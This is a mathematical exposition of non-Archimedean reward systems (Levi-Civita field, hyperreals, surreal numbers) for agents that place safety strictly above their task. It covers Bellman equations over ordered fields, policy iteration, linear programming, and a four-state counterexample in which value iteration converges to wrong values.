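The Levi-Civita field is real closed. Shamseddine and Berz (2002) explain in *Intermediate Values and Inverse Functions on Non-Archimedean Fields* that this is because rational exponents, unlike whole numbers, can always be divided by 2, 3 and so on. For example, every positive element has the form aε^q(1 + δ), where a is a positive real number, q is the lowest exponent and δ is infinitesimal or zero. Its square root is √a × ε^(q/2) times the usual series for √(1 + δ). Shamseddine and Berz consider non-Archimedean extensions of the reals that have no gaps of Hammond's kind and whose exponents are real numbers. The Laurent series are the smallest of these fields,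 and the Levi-Civita field is the smallest one that is also real closed.

Left-finite exponents are also convenient for computers. Below any chosen cut-off, a number has only finitely many terms, and so does a product of two numbers. Shamseddine's *New Elements of Analysis on the Levi-Civita Field* (1999) uses this to calculate derivatives. For example, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, the coefficient of ε in (3 + ε)² = 9 + 6ε + ε². As with Laurent series, a computer can't distinguish two numbers that agree on every term up to the cut-off.

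Even with all these roots, the Levi-Civita field lacks some properties of the real numbers. A continuous real function on a closed interval always has a maximum, but Shamseddine and Berz give a simple continuous function on the field's interval from −1 to 1 that has none. The function subtracts from each number the real number nearest to it. The result is always infinitesimal or zero, and there is no largest infinitesimal. An agent whose actions range over such an interval might therefore have no best action. An agent that chooses from a finite list of actions always has a best one, whichever ordered field its rewards come from.

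### Hyperreal numbers

An infinite sequence of real numbers defines a hyperreal number. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … defines ω, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … defines ε. Arithmetic works entry by entry, so εω is 1, 1, 1, …, which is the number 1. The break-even risk 3/(4 + ω) is 3/5, 3/6, 3/7, …, whose nth entry is the break-even risk for a finite penalty of n.

The scores of the delivery routes can be compared in the same way. Route A's score, 10 − 0.01ω, is the sequence 9.99, 9.98, 9.97, …, and route D's score is 1, 1, 1, …. A's entries are larger than D's for the first 899 entries, equal at entry 900 and smaller from then on. Finitely many exceptions don't affect how hyperreals are ordered, so D's score is greater than A's.

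To decide whether a sequence such as 1, −1, 1, −1, … is positive or negative, we need a free ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of positions count as large. Exactly one of any set and its complement must be large. Finite sets are never large, any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large. Two sequences define the same hyperreal if they agree at a large set of positions, and one is greater than another if it is greater at a large set of positions. The alternating sequence therefore equals 1 if the set of odd positions is large, and −1 if the set of even positions is large.

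Logicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but can't construct one explicitly. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which uses hyperreals to give values to divergent sums, shows how this affects the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … Its partial sums are 1, −1, 2, −2, … The total is ω/2 + 1/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions and −ω/2 if it doesn't, so even the sign of the total depends on the choice of ultrafilter.

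Hammond also points out that if the positions are split into a million sets, each containing every millionth position from a different starting point, exactly one of the sets is large. The comparison of two hyperreals may therefore ignore 999,999 out of every million entries. He considers the hyperreals useful for proving theorems but wants something more intuitive for decision theory.

A computer can store a formula for a sequence, and for some formulas it can also tell which of two sequences is larger. For example, any rational function of n eventually keeps the same sign, so the choice of ultrafilter doesn't affect the result. If a sequence changes sign forever, the computer may have no way to calculate which sign the ultrafilter assigns to it.

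The hyperreals obey the transfer principle: any first-order statement that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. A first-order statement can refer to all numbers or some number, but not to all sets of numbers. "Every positive number has a square root" is first-order, and so is "every polynomial of degree n has a root" for each odd n, so the hyperreals are real closed. The Archimedean property doesn't carry over in its original form, because the transferred version counts infinite whole numbers such as ω among the natural numbers.

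### Surreal numbers

The surreal numbers originate from the mathematician John Conway's work on two-player games. Each is a pair of sets of previously constructed surreal numbers, written {L | R}, where every member of L must be less than every member of R. It is the simplest number that lies between the two sets, where "simplest" means constructed earliest. The construction starts with two empty sets:

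- 0 = { | }
- 1 = {0 | }
- 1/2 = {0 | 1}
- ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | }
- ε = {0 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, …}

For two surreals x and y, x ≤ y exactly when no left member of x is at least y and no right member of y is at most x. Checking this requires comparisons with earlier numbers, which eventually lead back to empty sets.

Addition is also defined in terms of earlier numbers. The left members of x + y are all sums of a left member of x with y, or of x with a left member of y, and the right members follow the same rule. To calculate ω − 1, we add −1 = { | 0} to ω. The left members are 0 − 1, 1 − 1, 2 − 1 and so on, and the only right member is ω + 0. So ω − 1 = {−1, 0, 1, 2, … | ω}, which is greater than every natural number but less than ω.

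The construction of the surreal numbers never stops, and it produces too many numbers to form a set. *Mini-Workshop* (Berarducci, Ehrlich and Kuhlmann, 2016) describes the surreals as a real closed field. The construction doesn't use an ultrafilter, but the sets L and R that define a surreal number can be infinite, so a computer needs finite descriptions of them and rules for reasoning about those descriptions. This is easy for some numbers, but there are too many surreals for each to have a finite description.

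### Convergence in the order topology

For the one-state machine with a discount factor of 0.9, the partial sums of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … approach 10 in the real numbers. Whether they still approach 10 in a number system with infinitesimals depends on how we define "approach".

In the order topology, a sequence converges to a limit if its distance from the limit eventually stays below any given positive tolerance. This is the ordinary definition for real numbers, but in a non-Archimedean field the tolerance can be infinitesimal.

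The sum of the first k terms is 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ), so its distance from 10 is 10 × 0.9ᵏ. This distance is always a positive real number, and ε is smaller than every positive real number. After a thousand terms the distance is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵, still infinitely many times larger than ε. The sums never come within ε of 10, so they don't converge to 10 in the order topology. They don't converge to anything else either, because each sum differs from the next by more than ε. Hammond notes that in this topology a sequence of real numbers converges only if it is constant from some point on.

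The series 1 + ε + ε² + …, by contrast, converges to 1/(1 − ε) in the Laurent series and the Levi-Civita field. After k terms, the sum differs from this limit by εᵏ/(1 − ε), which eventually falls below any positive number in these fields. *On the analyticity of WLUD^∞ functions of one variable and WLUD^∞ functions* (2021) reports that a series of such numbers converges in the order topology whenever its terms tend to zero. This rule fails for real numbers, where the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to zero but the sum grows without limit. That series isn't a counterexample here, because 1/k never falls below ε and so doesn't tend to zero in the order topology.

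A fixed-point theorem that Shamseddine and Berz use also requires infinitesimal steps. It guarantees exactly one solution of x = f(x) if f multiplies the distance between any two points by an infinitesimal of at least a certain order, such as ε. The function 1 + εx meets this condition, but 1 + 0.9x doesn't. Algebra gives 10 as the solution of x = 1 + 0.9x, but repeatedly applying the function to zero gives the partial sums above.

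### Coefficientwise convergence

For Laurent series and the Levi-Civita field, these sums do approach 10 under a weaker notion of convergence. A sequence converges coefficientwise if, for each power of ε, the coefficients converge as real numbers. In the partial sums 1, 1.9, 2.71, …, the coefficient of ε⁰ converges to 10 and all the others are zero.

A geometric series can also converge coefficientwise when its ratio has an infinitesimal part. With ratio 0.9 + ε, the sum is 1/(0.1 − ε), which is 10 + 100ε + 1000ε² + … With ratio 1 − ε, the series doesn't converge, because the finite part of the sum after k terms is k, which grows without limit. The formula for a geometric series still gives 1/ε = ω in this case.

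*Power iteration for matrices with power series entries* (Ebker, Muranova and Schmidt, 2023) uses a closely related notion called weak convergence, which requires the coefficients to converge at a common rate for all exponents below any given bound. If the exponents in all the terms of a sequence together form a left-finite set, weak and coefficientwise convergence are equivalent. The paper proves that power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeated multiplication, still converges weakly for suitable matrices over the Levi-Civita field with complex coefficients. It also includes a Python implementation. So an iterative algorithm can work with infinitesimals, provided one judges convergence by the coefficients.

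However, coefficientwise limits don't always preserve the order of the field. Every term of ε − 0.9ᵏ is negative, but the coefficientwise limit is ε, which is positive. A sequence of negative real numbers can't have a positive limit. In value iteration, the best action under every estimate can therefore differ from the best action under the limit.

### Convergence in the hyperreals

Hyperreals have no coefficients with which to define convergence, and sequences of them converge in the order topology even more rarely. The sequence ε, ε², ε³, … tends to zero in the Levi-Civita field but not in the hyperreals, where the number represented by the sequence 1, 1/2², 1/3³, … is positive and smaller than every εᵏ. For any list of positive hyperreals, there is a positive hyperreal smaller than all of them. A sequence of hyperreals indexed by the natural numbers therefore converges in the order topology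 only if it is eventually constant.

Another approach is to use the transfer principle to let the number of terms be infinite. The sum of the first ω terms of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is 10(1 − 0.9^ω), where 0.9^ω is the infinitesimal given by the sequence 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, …. With a large enough infinite number of terms, the sum comes within any positive tolerance of 10. Coming within ε takes about 9.5 × ln(10ω) terms, which is infinite but far less than ω. However, a computer can carry out only a finite number of steps.

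*Evaluating the Infinite* similarly derives that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1 − 1/2^ω. It suggests rounding finite results to the nearest real number where such discrepancies are unwanted, which would give exactly 10 for the machine with a discount factor of 0.9. But rounding would also remove infinitesimal task rewards. Route A's score of 10ε − 0.01 would become −0.01, and routes C and D would tie at zero.

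### Alexander's semi-Archimedean theorem

Alexander considers Laurent series, hyperreals and surreals, three of these systems, as sources of rewards. He thinks Laurent series would be fairly practical for many simple environments and would solve the cancer-treatment problem, but he also proves a theorem showing that they have limits.

The theorem uses Alexander's relation x ≪ y, "x is significantly less than y". For positive Laurent series, this holds if y has a lower leading exponent than x, or if their leading exponents are equal and y's leading coefficient is larger by at least a fixed r. Alexander then defines the step from x to y as a big increase if some infinite sequence of significant increases starts at x and has every term significantly less than y. For example, with r = 1, going from 1 to ω is a big increase because every term of 1, 2, 3, … is significantly less than ω. A system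 is semi-Archimedean if every infinite sequence of big increases eventually passes any given element.

Alexander proves that the Laurent series are semi-Archimedean. A big increase from a positive series must lower the leading exponent, because if the exponent stayed the same, finitely many increases of r would pass the target. Exponents are whole numbers, so each big increase lowers the leading exponent by at least 1, and an infinite sequence of such increases eventually has a lower leading exponent than any given series. The sequence 1, ω, ω², … therefore passes every Laurent series, whereas in the hyperreals the number 1, 2², 3³, … is greater than every power of ω.

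According to Alexander, the strength of mathematical theories is not semi-Archimedean, so rewards that are Laurent series can't measure it accurately. He concludes that such rewards probably wouldn't lead to AGI, for the same reason real-valued rewards wouldn't. The hyperreals aren't semi-Archimedean either, but because they depend on an ultrafilter, he expects them to be useful only for proving abstract results about agents. He considers the surreals, or a computable part of them, the most promising candidate, though he hesitates to call them practical. Even simple calculations would require sophisticated software for symbolic logic, and any particular machine could understand only part of the system.

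But Alexander doesn't consider the Levi-Civita field, and his proof fails there because exponents needn't be whole numbers. The numbers ω^(1/2), ω^(3/4), ω^(7/8), … form an infinite sequence of big increases that never passes ω. The Levi-Civita field can represent any ranking of the theories an agent could type, because there are only countably many finite texts, and any countable ranking can be matched to rational numbers in the same order. A theory with the number q could then earn a reward of ω^q. Working out the right q for each theory may be impossible, but surreal rewards wouldn't make it easier to find out which theory is stronger. So if the problem with Laurent series is that they are semi-Archimedean, the Levi-Civita field is enough to solve it.

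### What two levels require

A robot that puts safety above its task needs hardly any of these numbers. If each injury subtracts ω from the score, every score has the form a − bω, where a and b are real. Adding two such scores, or multiplying one by a real probability or discount factor, gives another score of the same form. For instance, a coin toss between routes A and C scores half of 10 − 0.01ω plus half of 4, which is 7 − 0.005ω. Scores are never multiplied together, so ω² never appears, and neither do roots or infinite series. If a and b are rational, a computer can store each score exactly as a pair of fractions and compare any two scores in at most two steps. Each further level of priority requires just one more coefficient.

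The break-even risk of 3/(4 + ω) is not of this form, but it matters only for working out which infinitesimal risks the robot would accept. In a finite MDP, the rational functions are enough even if the designer puts infinitesimals into the model itself, such as a transition probability of ε or a discount factor of 1 − ε. Evaluating a policy exactly means solving finitely many linear equations, which takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. At a discount factor of 1 − ε, the value V of the machine that earns 1 per step satisfies V = 1 + (1 − ε)V, so V = 1/ε = ω, even though the partial sums of its discounted rewards converge in neither sense.

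## Bellman equations over an ordered field

In a finite MDP, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution in any ordered field, and a computer that does exact arithmetic in the field can find it in finitely many steps.

### Evaluating a policy level by level

Once we fix a policy, each state has a single reward and a single list of transition probabilities, so the Bellman equation no longer contains a maximum and becomes the linear system V = r + γPV. Here V and r have one entry per state, and P is the matrix of transition probabilities.

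This system has exactly one solution in every ordered field if 0 ≤ γ < 1. If V and W both solve it, their difference D satisfies D = γPD. Let M be the largest absolute value among D's entries. Each entry of PD is a weighted average of entries of D, so no entry of γPD has an absolute value above γM. Hence M ≤ γM. Since γ < 1, M must be 0, so V = W. A square linear system with at most one solution always has one, so a solution exists. γ need not be real, so the argument also covers γ = 1 − ε.

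Suppose the delivery robot is always either at its depot or on the street. Each injury subtracts ω from the reward, and we set γ = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short.

| State | Action | Expected reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Leave | 0 | Street |
| Depot | Sort parcels | 1 | Depot |
| Depot | Idle | 0 | Depot |
| Street | Drive fast | 15 − 0.03ω | Depot |
| Street | Drive slowly | 6 − 0.015ω | Depot |

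If the robot always leaves the depot and drives fast, its values satisfy

- V(street) = 15 − 0.03ω + 0.5V(depot)
- V(depot) = 0.5V(street)

Write each value as x − yω. The discount factor and the transition probabilities are real, so no multiplication moves anything between the finite part and the multiple of ω. The system therefore splits into two ordinary real ones:

- Task: x(street) = 15 + 0.5x(depot) and x(depot) = 0.5x(street), which give 20 and 10.
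- Injuries: y(street) = 0.03 + 0.5y(depot) and y(depot) = 0.5y(street), which give 0.04 and 0.02.

The policy is worth 20 − 0.04ω on the street and 10 − 0.02ω at the depot.

With more levels, each power of ε has its own system of real linear equations. All of these systems have the same matrix, I − γP, so one factorisation is enough for every level. The values contain only powers of ε that appear in the rewards. Hyperreal rewards cannot be separated into coefficients in this way, but the inverse of I − γP is still a real matrix, so each value is a sum of the rewards with real weights.

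### Infinitesimal probabilities

The levels no longer separate if γ or P contains infinitesimals. Suppose the robot sorts parcels at the depot and drives slowly on the street. Its values are then 2 at the depot and 7 − 0.015ω on the street. Now suppose that each time it sorts parcels, it has a probability of ε of rolling out of the door and ending up on the street. The equation for the depot becomes

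V(depot) = 1 + 0.5[(1 − ε)V(depot) + εV(street)]

The term εV(street) contains ε × (−0.015ω), which is −0.015, so the finite part of the depot's value depends on the infinite part of the street's. Solving both equations together gives

V(depot) = (3.97 + 12ε)/(2 + ε) = 1.985 + 5.0075ε − …

An infinitesimal chance of an infinite penalty reduces the depot's value by 0.015, a finite amount that a slightly higher reward for sorting parcels would offset.

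The solution is a ratio of two polynomials in ε. This follows from Cramer's rule, which expresses each unknown in a linear system as one determinant divided by another, because a determinant is a sum of products of the system's coefficients. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) use the same rule in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* to show that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.

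Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi (2022), in *Non-Standard Analysis Revisited*, solve similar systems for Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices or rewards. In one chain with five states, the fifth can be entered only from the second, with infinitesimal probability ε. In the long run, the chain spends an infinitesimal share of its time in the fifth state, 22ε/(127 + 9ε). If the probability of leaving that state is also ε, the share becomes 22/(149 − 13ε), or about 15%. The share depends on how the probability of entering the state compares with that of leaving it, so designers can't ignore a state just because the probability of entering it at any given step is infinitesimal.

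### The transfer argument

The Bellman equation for the best policy contains a maximum, so it is no longer linear. We can still carry the result for real-valued rewards over to other fields, because Alfred Tarski proved that any first-order statement about addition, multiplication and order that is true of the real numbers is true in every real closed field. In *Parametric linear programs and convex hulls*, Joswig, Loho and colleagues (2015) apply this theorem to the Puiseux series, a part of the Levi-Civita field in which the exponents of each series have a common denominator.

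Take MDPs with two states and two actions in each. The data are four rewards, eight transition probabilities and γ. The statement to transfer is:

*For all rewards, all γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and all nonnegative probabilities that sum to 1 for each state and action, exactly one pair of values satisfies the Bellman equation, and some deterministic policy has those values.*

Every part of this is first-order. "V(s) is the maximum of two numbers" means V(s) is at least as large as both and equal to one of them. There are four deterministic policies, so "some deterministic policy" is four linear systems joined by "or". We could also add that no stationary policy, randomised or not, has a higher value in either state, because a stationary policy consists of finitely many probabilities.

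The result needs a separate first-order statement for each number of states and actions, because first-order statements about a field can't quantify over natural numbers. Each of these statements transfers, so the result holds for every finite MDP with rewards in the Levi-Civita field, the hyperreals or the surreals.

The rational functions of ε and the Laurent series aren't real closed, so Tarski's theorem doesn't cover them directly, but the Levi-Civita field contains both. If an MDP's data are rational functions, its Bellman equation has a unique solution in the Levi-Civita field, and some deterministic policy has those values. By Cramer's rule, the values are rational functions too. The same reasoning applies to Laurent series.

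Claims about limits of infinitely many iterations do not transfer. In every ordered field, k passes of value iteration reduce the largest error to at most γᵏ times its starting size, which is a first-order statement for any fixed k. Over the real numbers, the error therefore eventually falls below any positive tolerance. But "eventually" means "for some natural number k", which isn't first-order, and with γ = 0.9 the bound 0.9ᵏ never falls below the infinitesimal ε. Value iteration can therefore fail to converge even though the Bellman equation has a unique solution. A policy whose actions depend on the whole history raises a similar difficulty, because its return is an infinite sum that no finite set of equations describes.

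### Why policy iteration stops

Policy iteration doesn't use limits. Each round solves a linear system exactly and then compares finitely many numbers.

Suppose the current policy has values V. The algorithm switches to a better action in every state that has one, which gives a new policy with rewards r′, transition matrix P′ and values V′. Let d be the immediate improvement, r′ + γP′V − V. It is positive in the states where the action changed and zero elsewhere. Subtracting V from both sides of V′ = r′ + γP′V′ gives

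V′ − V = d + γP′(V′ − V)

The smallest entry of V′ − V is at least γ times an average of the entries, and so at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the smallest entry can't be negative. So no state has lost value, and every state where the action changed has gained at least d.

Each new policy is therefore better than the last, and the algorithm never returns to an old one. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies (six for the robot), so the algorithm must stop. It stops only when no action improves on V, which is exactly when V satisfies the Bellman equation.

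Starting from the policy of leaving the depot and driving fast, the robot compares these values:

| State | Action | Value with V(street) = 20 − 0.04ω and V(depot) = 10 − 0.02ω |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Leave | 10 − 0.02ω |
| Depot | Sort parcels | 6 − 0.01ω |
| Depot | Idle | 5 − 0.01ω |
| Street | Drive fast | 20 − 0.04ω |
| Street | Drive slowly | 11 − 0.025ω |

The new policy is to sort parcels and drive slowly. Its exact values are 2 and 7 − 0.015ω. Leaving the depot would now be worth 3.5 − 0.0075ω, idling 1, and driving fast 16 − 0.03ω. None of these is an improvement, so the algorithm stops after two evaluations. Once this robot reaches the depot, it stays there, giving up almost all its task reward to avoid a small risk, as the robot that took route D did.

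The argument for termination also proves, without Tarski's theorem, that some deterministic policy satisfies the Bellman equation in any ordered field. The solution is also unique. If V and W are both solutions and V − W is largest at state s, then the action that is best at s according to V is worth V(s) under V and at most W(s) under W. So V(s) − W(s) is at most γ times an average of the entries of V − W, which means the largest entry can't be positive. Exchanging V and W shows that they are equal. This result therefore doesn't require real closed fields, although the transfer argument remains useful for theorems whose proofs are harder to repeat.

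### Linear programming over ordered fields

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. To solve an MDP this way, one minimises the sum of the values V(s) subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

The optimal values satisfy these inequalities, and any V that satisfies them is at least as large in every state, so the optimal values are the minimum. As Joswig and colleagues explain, the basic theorems of linear programming hold over any ordered field. The simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves between corners of the region of permitted solutions, is therefore also valid there.

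Operations researchers have used this fact for decades. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, credit Charnes and Cooper with first noticing that the simplex method works in non-Archimedean fields. Jeroslow's *Asymptotic Linear Programming* (1973) gives an algorithm for linear programs whose coefficients are rational functions of one parameter. The algorithm finds a formula for the optimal solution that holds whenever the parameter is large enough.

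Jeroslow was partly motivated by a problem much like choosing λ. The "big M method" starts the simplex method by adding artificial variables and penalizing them with a coefficient M in the objective. M has to be large enough to drive these variables to zero, but how large depends on the linear program. According to Joswig and colleagues, Jeroslow used ordered fields of rational functions to make the method rigorous. M can then be an infinite element of the field, which avoids having to choose a number.

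Hordijk and colleagues apply the simplex method over rational functions to MDPs, but their infinitesimal is in the discount factor and their rewards are real. They write γ as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is an interest rate, and look for a Blackwell optimal policy, which is one that is optimal for every small enough positive ρ. A rational function of ρ is positive in the field exactly when it is positive for all small enough positive real ρ, so solving the linear program with an infinitesimal ρ finds a Blackwell optimal policy.

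They illustrate the method with Howard's taxicab problem, in which a driver in one of three towns chooses between two ways of finding the next fare. At γ = 0, the driver should choose the action with the larger immediate reward in each town: 8, 16 and 7. As γ rises, the other action becomes better in the second town at about 0.14, in the third at about 0.52 and in the first at about 0.79. The optimal policy does not change after that, so the last policy is also optimal at γ = 1 − ε. More generally, *The Value Functions of Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows that the optimal value, as a function of γ, is the maximum of finitely many rational functions.

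The calculations take more work than with real numbers. Hordijk and colleagues show that each entry in the simplex method's working table is a ratio of two polynomials. For an MDP with N states, the polynomials have degree at most N, except for a few numerators, whose degree can reach N + 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik object that the method finishes in finitely many steps but has no guarantee on its running time, and they know of no available implementation for MDPs.

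This objection has much less force for infinite penalties. Every linear program has a companion called its dual, with the same optimal value. For an MDP, the dual's unknowns x(s, a) are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes action a in state s, if we start one run in each state. The dual maximises Σ r(s, a)x(s, a), subject to

Σₐ x(s′, a) = 1 + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′, with no x(s, a) negative

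The rewards don't appear in these constraints, so if only the rewards contain ω, the region of permitted solutions is an ordinary real one. Its corners correspond to the deterministic policies, and ω matters only when the algorithm compares them. Joswig and colleagues single out this type of program as a special case. For the robot that sorts parcels and drives slowly, the discounted number of visits is 3 for the depot and 1 for the street. The total is 3 × 1 + 1 × (6 − 0.015ω) = 9 − 0.015ω, which is the sum of the two values found earlier.

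The transfer argument can also apply to bounds on running time. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) bounds the number of simplex steps in terms of the numbers of states and actions, regardless of the discount factor. For fixed numbers of states and actions, the claim that the method stops within this many steps is a first-order statement, so the bound also holds with infinite penalties. It holds even with γ = 1 − ε, where any bound proportional to 1/(1 − γ) would be infinite. But it applies only to MDPs in which the current state and action determine the next state, as in the robot's original table, and the paper leaves open whether policy iteration has a similar bound.

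### Optimal policies in lexicographic MDPs

Shakerinava and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for reward vectors compared lexicographically. Suppose the MDP is finite and every level's discount factor, a diagonal entry of their matrix Γ(e), is less than 1. Then a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when, in every state, it chooses only actions whose vector of Q-values is lexicographically highest. Since a finite list of vectors has a lexicographically highest member, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

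The proof applies the ordinary theorem for real-valued rewards to one level at a time:

1. Ignore every level except the first. This leaves an ordinary MDP, and the policies that are optimal from every state are those that choose only actions with the highest first-level Q-value.
2. Delete all other actions. At least one action remains in each state, and every policy in the smaller MDP is optimal at the first level.
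3. Solve the smaller MDP for the second level, again delete every action that isn't best, and continue until no levels remain.

For the robot, the first level is minus the expected discounted number of injuries. At this level, sorting and idling at the depot both have a Q-value of 0, while leaving has a Q-value of −0.0075. On the street, the Q-value is −0.015 for driving slowly and −0.03 for driving fast, so the first round deletes leaving and driving fast. At the task level, sorting has a Q-value of 2 and idling followed by sorting has a Q-value of 1, so the second round deletes idling. The remaining policy is the one that policy iteration found.

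The third step needs some care because levels can interact. The second-level return satisfies

u₂(e·τ) = r₂(e) + Γ₂₁(e)u₁(τ) + Γ₂₂(e)u₂(τ)

so it depends on the first-level return of the rest of the run. But after the first round of deletions, all remaining policies have the same expected first-level return from any given state. The middle term therefore has the same expected value under all of them, and one can add it to the reward r₂. The second level is then an ordinary MDP with discount factor Γ₂₂(e).

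If Γ(e) is diagonal and every level has the same real discount factor, this theorem and the one for ordered fields describe the same problem, with the vector (u₁, u₂) written as the number u₁ω + u₂. Shakerinava and colleagues' version also allows a different discount factor at each level, whereas the ordered-field version allows infinitesimals in the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

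Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the basic properties of optimal policies don't depend on the continuity axiom. In constrained MDPs, which also violate independence, an optimal policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. But their theorem doesn't cover their own model with a single unsafe outcome, because the discount factor for safety in that model is exactly 1.

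## Why value iteration can converge to the wrong values

The Bellman equation has exactly one solution in any ordered field, but value iteration doesn't always approach it. Value iteration can settle on values that don't solve the equation, even in an MDP with only four states. Doing the arithmetic with infinite numbers instead of vectors doesn't prevent this, because the comparisons come out the same.

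### Where the usual proof breaks

For real-valued rewards, the proof that value iteration converges has two steps. The Bellman operator T takes one guess V and returns the next guess TV. The distance between two guesses is their largest difference in any state.

1. T shrinks distances by a factor of γ. If V and W differ by at most d in every state, the Q-value of each action differs by at most γd, because the rewards cancel and an average of differences of at most d is itself at most d. The maximum of a list can't change by more than its most-changed entry, so TV and TW also differ by at most γd.
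2. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, an operator that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any first guess.

*CertRL* (2020) contains a version of this proof that the proof-checking program Coq has verified. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds a bound on the loss from stopping early. With γ = 0.9, a policy that acts on estimates within 0.01 of the true values loses at most 0.18.

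When safety has strict priority, the notion of convergence determines which of the two steps fails. In the order topology, T still shrinks distances by a factor of γ, but this no longer guarantees convergence because 0.9ᵏ never falls below an infinitesimal tolerance.

If we judge convergence by the coefficients instead, 0.9ᵏ does tend to zero, but T no longer shrinks distances, because the lexicographic maximum jumps at ties. The maximum of (0, 5) and (d, 0) is (0, 5) when d is 0 but (d, 0) when d is a billionth, so a tiny change at the safety level removes 5 units of task reward.

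Measuring distances differently doesn't help. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) points out that the lexicographic maximum can increase distances under every norm. In the example above, as d shrinks, (d, 0) gets arbitrarily close to (0, 0) in any norm, but the two maxima stay about as far apart as (0, 5) and (0, 0).

### A four-state counterexample

Let γ = 0.9, and write values as vectors with safety first. The agent chooses between two actions in a start state, neither of which has an immediate reward:

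- Action a leads to state X, which costs 1 at the safety level on every step, forever.
- Action b leads to state Y, which costs 10 at the safety level once, pays 5 at the task level and ends the run.

The true value of X is (−10, 0), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the true value of Y is (−10, 5). One step earlier, a is worth (−9, 0) and b is worth (−9, 4.5). The safety values tie, so b is the better action.

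Value iteration starts with every state's value set to zero. The table shows its estimate for X after k passes and the values it then compares in the start state.

| k | X | Action a | Action b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | (−9, 4.5) | a |
| 2 | (−1.9, 0) | (−1.71, 0) | (−9, 4.5) | a |
| 10 | (−6.513, 0) | (−5.862, 0) | (−9, 4.5) | a |
| 100 | (−9.99973, 0) | (−8.99976, 0) | (−9, 4.5) | a |

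The safety estimate for X is −10(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is greater than −10 for every k. So value iteration always chooses a, and its estimates for the start state converge to (−9, 0) instead of (−9, 4.5). The limit isn't a solution of the Bellman equation, because if we apply T to the limiting values, X and Y tie at −10 and the value of the start state changes to (−9, 4.5).

*CertRL* helps explain this by showing that the estimates after n passes are the optimal values for a run of n steps. In such a run, a really is safer than b, because some of X's penalties would have come after the last step. Each pass therefore gives the right values for a finite run, but these don't converge to the right values for an endless one.

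With infinite numbers, a is worth −9ω(1 − 0.9ᵏ) and b is worth −9ω + 4.5. Action a is ahead by 9 × 0.9ᵏω − 4.5, which is infinite for every k, so value iteration never switches to b. With a finite penalty weight of 1,000, it would switch at k = 73, and with a weight of a million, at k = 138.

### Which values can go wrong

The safety values always converge correctly, because the first entry of a lexicographic maximum is the ordinary maximum of the first entries. Only values at lower levels can be wrong, but their errors can be arbitrarily large. If Y gave a reward of 5 million instead of 5, the agent would lose 4.5 million units of task reward without becoming any safer.

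The delivery robot at its depot doesn't have this problem. Sorting parcels and idling both carry no risk, so if value iteration starts from zero, their safety values stay exactly zero after every pass, and the task level decides between them correctly. The same is true of any tie at zero risk. The problem arises when actions have the same positive total harm but the harm occurs at different times.

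Changing the initial estimate can make value iteration work in one example but fail in another. If the estimate for X starts at −100, it approaches −10 from below, so b always looks safer and value iteration converges to the right values. But if the reward of 5 came from X instead of Y, the same initial estimate would make the agent reject X forever.

Another approach is to start from an upper bound and let the estimates fall. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves convergence this way for a different constrained problem, in which each state has a set of possible values rather than one value. The sets shrink with each pass, and anything that belongs to all of them also belongs to their intersection. Under lexicographic order, however, a lower bound on every estimate may not hold for their limit. In the counterexample, where zero is an upper bound, every estimate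 for the start state is lexicographically greater than (−9, 4.5), but their limit, (−9, 0), is less.

Gabor and colleagues nevertheless argue that value iteration converges to the solution. They reason that because the safety values converge and each state has finitely many actions, the set of actions that look safest must eventually stop changing, after which the task level is an ordinary contraction. In the counterexample, the set does stop changing, but it ends up containing only action a, even though b is equally safe.

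The set may also keep changing forever. Suppose b instead pays 5 at the task level immediately and leads to two states that alternate, the first costing 1.9 at the safety level and the second nothing. The safety costs after k passes are then:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.439 |
| Alternating states | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.439 | 3.439 |

The two costs are equal for every even k, and X looks safer for every odd k. The task value of the start state therefore alternates between 5 and 0 and never converges. This gap affects only the convergence claim. Gabor and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique and that policy improvement is valid, and neither result depends on that claim. Skalse and colleagues, whose learning algorithms include the 1998 one as a special case, list a proof of convergence among their contributions.

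### Exact policy iteration and rounding

Policy iteration solves the counterexample in one improvement step. If it starts with action a, solving the linear equations exactly gives −10ω for X, −10ω + 5 for Y and −9ω for the start state. Action b has value 0.9 × (−10ω + 5) = −9ω + 4.5, which is higher, so the policy switches to b, and no further switch improves it.

This depends on exact arithmetic. Most programs store numbers in binary with about 16 significant digits, and 0.9 has no exact binary form. As a result, 1/(1 − 0.9) comes out as 10.000000000000002, so X looks slightly worse than Y. Here the error happens to favour the right action, but if X earned the reward of 5 instead, the program would give up that reward because of a rounding error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the safety values.

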